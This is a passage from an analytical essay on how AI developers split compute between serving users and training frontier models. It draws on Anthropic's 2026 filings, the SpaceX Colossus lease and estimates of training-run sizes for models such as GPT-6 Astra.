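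The number of requests appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on T. More requests lower quality, but they don't change which T is best. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives 1/T = s/(C − T), and so

T = C/(1 + s)

This is Epoch AI's rule again, with s = β/α. Some examples:

| Case | Total | Requests | s | Training | Serving | Compute per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
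| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Four times the requests | 100 | 40 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Compute per request matters more | 100 | 10 | 2 | 33 | 67 | 6.7 |
| Four times the requests, same quality | 200 | 40 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |

When requests quadruple and total compute stays the same, training keeps its 50 units and each request gets a quarter as much compute as before. A developer could reduce compute per request with shorter reasoning traces, smaller models or lower default effort. Anthropic lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. In the last row, quality stays constant instead, and training compute and total compute both double.

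Reasoning can still reduce training's share of compute in this model, by making compute per request more useful. If it raises s from 1 to 2, training's best share falls from a half to a third, however many requests there are. A rise in s from 0.4 to 1 would be enough to explain the whole fall in research's share of OpenAI's compute, from about 71% to 50%. If that was the cause, OpenAI would have been right to make the change even without a shortage.

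Nobody has published a good estimate of s for reasoning models. The survey's highest estimate of s is 1.7, for training a smaller model on more text. Reasoning models developed from chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, but the survey gives no figures for it.

### Where the stylised model fails

In the model, a developer can always use a little less compute per answer. Much agentic work doesn't allow this, because an agent that stops halfway through fixing a bug may have produced nothing useful. Suppose every request needs at least 5 units. Ten requests then take 50 of the developer's 100 units, and 15 take 75, which leaves 25 for training. The crowding-out argument describes this case. Real products fall between the two cases, and a developer that can't reduce the compute per answer can still turn some requests away.

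The model also assumes a fixed number of requests, but that number depends on quality. A better AI model attracts users, and answers produced with less compute drive some away. If the developer cares only about quality, this doesn't change the best split of compute, because the split that gives the highest quality for any fixed number of requests is also the best after users react.

But developers also care about revenue, which changes the division. Suppose the developer adds a term r log(D·i) to its goal, where D·i is the compute it sells and r is the weight it puts on revenue. Training's best share becomes 1/(1 + s + r). If s is 1, raising r from 0 to 1 cuts that share from a half to a third. The weight on revenue probably rises when customers are waiting to pay or when the company is about to sell shares, so a surge in demand can reduce training.

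Timing is another problem. Training done this month improves a model that customers will use months from now, while a surge in demand is for a model the developer has already trained. Epoch AI acknowledges that its analysis assumes developers foresee demand perfectly. A developer surprised by demand can't go back and train the current model for longer. It can only use less compute for each answer, limit usage, find more chips or take compute from the next model.

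Epoch AI also warns that the known trade-offs may "run out of steam". Each typically covers about one order of magnitude. A developer that has already used all of them to make serving cheaper has to meet further demand with more chips.

### Anthropic's revenue and its compute bill

Customers' payments can increase total compute, and Anthropic's stock-market filings are the best public record of how payments and compute grow together. The table combines figures from Rijo, Forlini, EconoTimes and Sacra. Figures for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction. Compute costs include both research and serving users.

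| 2026 | Revenue | Compute costs | Left after compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.3 billion | 72 cents |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 48 cents |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 58 cents |

Customers paid for all of Anthropic's compute in every quarter, including what its researchers used. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

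In the third quarter, though, compute costs rose by 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, up from 32 cents in the second quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

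Some of the additional spending also went to higher prices rather than more computing. Anthropic says that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but does not say how much more. If it cost 50% more, the $5.0 billion would have bought only as much compute as $3.3 billion buys under a long contract.

Anthropic had little choice if it wanted chips quickly. Its revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters, much too fast for contracts signed a year or two ahead to keep up. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic procures short-term compute "during periods of high demand" and intends to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity.

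Whether this demand helped or hurt research depends on what Anthropic would have done with fewer customers, which has to be estimated. Suppose its third-quarter revenue had stayed at the second quarter's $11.6 billion. Serving costs aren't public, so the table uses both 15 cents per dollar of revenue, in line with the reported 85% margin, and 30 cents, in case that margin leaves out part of the business.

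| Research compute in the third quarter | If serving costs 15 cents per dollar | If serving costs 30 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | $7.3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Weaker demand, no short-term compute | $3.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Weaker demand, all the same short-term compute | $8.1 billion | $6.4 billion |

If Anthropic rented the expensive short-term chips only because customers were waiting, their demand more than doubled its research compute. If it would have rented all of them anyway, demand reduced its research compute by 10% to 25%. Demand reduced research compute only if Anthropic would still have rented more than about 70 to 85% of those chips with fewer customers.

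A lack of cash didn't limit Anthropic's compute in 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Extra revenue therefore didn't automatically lead to an equal increase in spending on chips.

Still, Anthropic probably would not have paid such prices for research alone, given Dario Amodei's caution about overbuying. Investors had also supplied most of that cash because they expected Anthropic's revenue to keep growing. So demand from users probably increased Anthropic's research compute in 2026, even if some of the additional chips went to serving them.

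### A training site rented to a competitor

A large part of Anthropic's additional compute came from Colossus 1, a site that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built to train its Grok models. The lease Anthropic announced in May 2026 covered all of the site's Nvidia GPUs, which numbered more than 220,000. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's prospectus later gave the terms as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 GPUs, some of them at the newer Colossus II.

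That comes to about $5.30 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the reported June rent for a B200, although many of the leased chips were older. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, announced the expansion at Colossus II. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that most of the compute was to go to inference for Claude subscribers.

Colossus 1, which SpaceX rented to Anthropic, was poorly suited to training, so Anthropic's users took fewer chips from xAI's training than it first appeared. According to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also had ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip generations. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026),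 the company was already training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

xAI is more likely to have given up training on the leased chips at Colossus II than on those at Colossus 1. If Colossus 1 accounts for 220,000 of the leased GPUs, the other 105,000 or so were at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model. If they were all GB200s, they were equivalent to about 260,000 H100e, a little under a fifth of the 1.4 million that xAI planned to have there. But SpaceX described the lease as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity", and it could spend the rent on chips for its own research.

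By October the deal had grown, and Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. Payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips were running, which Anthropic expected in December. That monthly amount is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in an average month of the third quarter.

SpaceX may also want the chips back. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short contract term. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the agreements after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

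For Anthropic, the lease supports the claim that demand pays for more compute than it takes, since its customers' money let it lease chips it would not otherwise have had. The lease moved chips from one developer to another without adding to the world's supply, so it would be a clear loss to frontier training only if SpaceX could have made good use of them.

### Chips that arrive late or not at all

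Anthropic has committed to far larger purchases. Its purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September 2026, came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

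Most of this won't help research soon. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of it in the twelve months after September 30, about 1.8 times its annual rate of compute spending in the third quarter. New chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay averaged one quarter, and about 12 million if it averaged two.

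Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. About $213.8 billion of the commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining loans, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure its facility lease. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic warns investors that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if suppliers' financing fails.

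Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely stopped lending to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out chips, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the conditions will be hard to meet.

SpaceX could take back its chips between early April and the end of May 2027, but Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the conditional $213.8 billion after September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's firmer long-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to that September, an average of $3.8 billion a month. SpaceX's $3.1 billion a month would be about 45% of the two combined. SpaceX would supply a smaller share of the chips because it charges more, but losing its chips would force Anthropic to choose within months between compute for its users and compute for its researchers.

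Demand could also fall short. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. If customers left, researchers could use the idle chips for a while, but Anthropic would have less money to pay for them.

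To reduce this risk, Anthropic has started leasing chips in its own data centres, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. The company reserves buildings and power early, but waits to commit to chips until it knows better how many it needs. This makes overbuying less likely, but ordering chips later means they arrive later, so a sudden rise in demand could again leave the company short of chips for several months.

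### How long two developers can outgrow the world

Even if every contract is fulfilled, a developer's compute can't keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

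If both developers keep growing fourfold a year, their combined share grows by a third each year. The table starts from a share of 20% at the end of 2025. The second row assumes that the world's stock of chips grows more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate it will eventually reach if chip sales keep growing only that fast.

| Growth of the world's compute | Share reaches 40% after | Share reaches 80% after |
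|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |

Epoch AI calls its version a naive illustration, and the developers may well slow down before then. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, although newer chips will do more with each watt. Google, Meta and xAI want more chips too, and the five companies together already had perhaps 40% of the world's compute, so all five have less room to grow faster than the world's total than two would.

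As long as there is room, a developer with growing revenue can outbid other users of AI chips. Many of these users are companies that run recommender systems, open models or scientific software, and outbidding them has little effect on frontier training. The SpaceX lease is an early case in which the chips came from another frontier developer.

Once a developer can no longer increase its share of the world's compute, its total can grow only as fast as the world's. If the compute it uses for serving grows faster than that, its research compute has to grow more slowly. For example, suppose a developer starts with its compute split evenly between serving and research, its total triples every year, and its serving compute quadruples every year. Its research compute would double in the first year and not grow at all in the second.

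| | Total compute | Serving | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After one year | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| After two years | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| After three years | 2,700 | 3,200 | none |

Research compute doubles in the first year, stops growing in the second and falls to zero by the third. Any developer would raise prices or ration users before research compute ran out. But a fairly small gap between growth in serving and growth in supply is enough to stop it growing within two years.

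Chip makers could prevent the squeeze by producing more, and revenue from users gives them a reason to do so. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output and most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies that pay for it. To keep compute growing fourfold a year once the room has gone, spending would have to more than double each year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed level, the world's stock of chips would still grow for years, but much more slowly than the compute used for either serving or research has grown so far.

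## How large a training run the remaining compute allows

The last premise of the crowding-out argument is that serving users leaves developers too little compute for the next frontier training run. We can test this by comparing how much computation the remaining chips could do in a few months with the size of the runs developers carry out.

### From chips to training compute

Four quantities determine how much compute a run uses:

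training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose OpenAI had used a tenth of its fleet at the end of 2025, 174,000 H100e, to train one model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

174,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is roughly 20 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the same formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP for that run.

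Half the fleet, about the share used for research in 2025, could have performed five times as many operations. The table shows results for different shares of the fleet, utilisation rates and run lengths.

| Share of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet | 90 days at 15% | 90 days at 30% | 270 days at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 25% | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 |
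| 50% | 1 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^27 |

The 15% column uses the bottom of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining. The last column uses nine months because Epoch AI argues that longer runs are not worthwhile. A run that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake an earlier one that is still going. Training in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would double every figure. Across the 90% interval for the fleet estimate, the results would be up to 28% lower or up to 25% higher.

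The table assumes that the chips can work together, which for pretraining usually means putting them in one place. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, it could complete a run of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate and could complete a run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions. Either site could easily hold a tenth of OpenAI's fleet, but only Colossus 2 could hold half of it.

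A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so developers planned many of the sites available in 2026 before agents became popular. A surge in user requests that year could use part of a site's capacity but couldn't reduce the total.

The premise was much more plausible at the start of 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs then, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Using around half of its chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", You said, because OpenAI needed them to serve users and run experiments. Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. That would have left 280,000 GPUs for research, and a training run using 250,000 of those would have left 30,000 for experiments.

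By the formula above, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 433,000 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic or 217,000 in 8-bit. That is 43% to 87% of You's figure for OpenAI's fleet, but only 12% to 25% of the fleet OpenAI had a year later. If OpenAI had stopped serving users in January 2025, it would have freed about 220,000 GPUs, whereas it added more than a million H100e that year.

### What developers have actually trained

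Few developers now publish their training compute. The table combines reported figures with calculations from the number of chips.

| Model | What is known about the run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days | About 2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five months | About 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Largest run in Epoch AI's summary | About 5 × 10^26 |
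| GPT-5, August 2025 | Probably smaller than GPT-4.5's | Below 2 × 10^26, if so |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | Roughly 0.6 to 1.8 × 10^27 |

Astra is the best recent test because OpenAI released it just before closing its $200 plan to new subscribers. OpenAI said Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). Greg Brockman wouldn't discuss the model's architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

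If each of these GPUs counts as 2.5 H100e, the run used about 250,000 H100e. The low estimate in the table assumes 90 days at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, and the high estimate assumes 120 days at 35% utilisation in 8-bit. The run may have used more chips or taken longer, so its total compute could exceed even the high estimate.

Those 250,000 H100e are 14% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of its fleet by the summer. Research had more than three times as many at the end of 2025. OpenAI could therefore have put more chips into Astra without taking any from users, if it had cut experiments and found room for the chips at a suitable site. Huang also said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next. If those are as fast as Astra's, they could complete 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation.

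Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The table implies growth of about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If growth had continued at four- to fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by Astra's release.

Astra was probably smaller than that. OpenAI's largest run grew three- to ninefold in the 18 months after GPT-4.5, or about two to four times a year. But another developer may have trained something larger without disclosing it. Epoch AI's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, more than a year after its release, so the fivefold trend is weak evidence about 2026.

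Anthropic hasn't disclosed the training compute of Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. A tenth of its fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and the New Carlisle site at its present size could complete about five times as much in the same time. Using either figure to estimate the actual runs would be circular, because it assumes Anthropic trained as much as its chips allowed. Epoch AI estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the earlier Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, but that method is also unreliable here because better training methods raise scores too.

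Google describes Gemini 4 as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). In July, chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that the next frontier models would need much larger base models. He also said that Google's first priority for its TPUs was to allocate what it needed to compete at the frontier of AGI development. By that account, frontier development comes before serving users, though Pichai was reassuring investors who doubted Gemini could keep up.

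Two weeks later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, argued that Google's cloud business had won the competition for chips. They estimate that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, in addition to the TPUs it rents. If they are right, Gemini is losing compute mainly to Google's cloud customers, not to its own users. Anthropic is one of those customers, so some of the compute would go into training Claude instead of Gemini.

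Grok 5's delay is even harder to explain by a shortage of chips. In November 2025 Elon Musk said the model would have 6 trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. If xAI also doubled the training text and used the same fraction of the weights for each token, the run would take four times Grok 4's compute, or 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could complete the run in under two months at 30% utilisation. But R&D World reports that Grok 5 missed its planned launch at the end of 2025, and SpaceX was still training it in May 2026. By then, SpaceX was renting chips to Anthropic because it had spare capacity.

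### Why GPT-5's run was smaller

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer training a new flagship with less compute than an earlier model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to a change in what extra training could achieve.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and reach the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a much cheaper training run.

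According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was in too much of a hurry to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models were better at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Reinforcement learning at a larger scale needed more good training tasks and many more experiments, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. A shortage of compute for those experiments may have limited GPT-5, even though OpenAI had enough chips for the final run.

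SemiAnalysis offers a different explanation. It says OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months, while OpenAI had problems with pretraining, its gains came from post-training alone. If so, more chips would not have been enough to produce a larger GPT-5. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed the problems, and Kan and colleagues report that OpenAI is working on a much larger model, code-named "Doug".

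Delays in building data centres probably also contributed. Transformer describes xAI's Colossus as the only site in 2025 thought to be large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Other developers would have had to connect several sites, which makes training less efficient. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas had only just opened that autumn, and OpenAI trained Astra there a year later.

Safety measures slowed some training at OpenAI in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and added monitoring that used about 20% as much compute as the inference it covered.

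These explanations predict different outcomes for OpenAI's later runs. If serving users had been the main limit on GPT-5, runs should have stayed small until OpenAI had enough chips to serve everyone. If the main limits were reinforcement learning, pretraining problems or unfinished sites, runs should have grown once OpenAI solved those problems, even during a shortage. Astra fits the second prediction. It also confirms Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. You's forecast that there would be no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027 is harder to check, because Astra's total includes post-training and could be above or below that figure.

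### A large run with fewer experiments

Serving more users would probably reduce the compute for experiments before it reduced the compute for the final training run. Suppose OpenAI has 872,000 H100e for research, half of its end-2025 fleet, and does a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The run uses 433,000 H100e, which leaves 439,000 for other research. If serving then takes another tenth of the fleet and the run stays the same size, other research falls to 265,000 H100e, a 40% reduction.

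An experiment at 1% of the final run's size would need about 4,300 H100e for the same 90 days. OpenAI could run about 101 of these experiments at once before the transfer and 61 afterwards. It would have to drop the other 40 or so, or run them later.

Running fewer experiments can also eventually lead to a smaller training run, because developers use experiments to decide whether a large run is worth the risk. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said a developer needs to know its methods are right before committing to a large run, according to Transformer. A developer that can't run enough experiments may choose a smaller model that it understands better.

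That may have happened with GPT-5, although OpenAI had not cut back on experiments. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its spending on research compute rose sharply in 2025. The need for experiments had grown faster than the compute available for them.

Serving users could delay OpenAI's largest training run by roughly five months at most. If OpenAI had stopped serving everyone at the end of 2025 and kept all its chips, its research compute would have doubled. With a large enough site, it could then have doubled both its largest run and its experiments. Frontier training compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so this would have brought a run of a given size forward by about that long. The real effect would be smaller, since users' payments help to buy the chips.

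The limit could tighten later. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Because runs have been getting longer, a fivefold increase in training compute has needed only about 3.6 times as much computing power at once. When runs stop getting longer, the same increase will need five times as much.

A developer whose fleet grows fourfold a year would then have to increase its largest run's share of the fleet by 25% each year. Starting from Astra's 14%, the run would need half the fleet after about five and a half years. OpenAI's compute spending is growing only threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the fleet grew at that rate, the run would need half of it after about two and a half years. At that point, users and the final run would compete directly for chips, unless the developer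 let its runs grow more slowly.

### The cost of serving a larger model

A developer may have enough chips to train a very large model but not enough to serve it. For each token, training takes about 6 operations per weight in use, and serving takes about 2:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

serving compute ≈ 2 × weights × tokens served

The most efficient way to use more training compute is usually to increase the number of weights and the amount of text in the same proportion. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of weights. With ten times the compute, a model would have about 3.2 times as many weights, and serving each token would take about 3.2 times as many operations.

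That can take far more compute than training. If OpenAI used half of its end-2025 fleet to serve one model, then replaced that model with one that took 3.2 times as much compute to run, the same traffic would need 2.8 million H100e instead of 872,000. Over a year, the additional serving would take about 18 times as much chip time as a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI would have enough chips for the training run but far too few to serve the new model to all its users.

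Developers can avoid this by training a model with fewer weights on more text, or by reserving the larger model for customers who will pay more. If only a tenth of the traffic in the example moved to it, OpenAI would need about 190,000 more H100e instead of 1.9 million.

A developer can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one and then serving the small one. The large model can then be worth training even if few customers use it. Epoch AI accepts that cheaper serving may have been one reason OpenAI kept GPT-5 small, but doubts that this mattered much, because OpenAI could have distilled a larger model.

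Reinforcement learning on a large model takes compute even if the model is later distilled into a smaller one, because the large model has to generate its own rollouts. This can limit a model's size even at a company with no customers. Brockman's earlier remark that OpenAI doesn't necessarily train the largest model it could was partly about this use of compute, so it isn't evidence of pressure from user demand alone.

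OpenAI ran short of chips to serve GPT-4.5, and also to serve Astra. Each time, it had already finished what was then probably its largest training run, and customers had to wait for the model.
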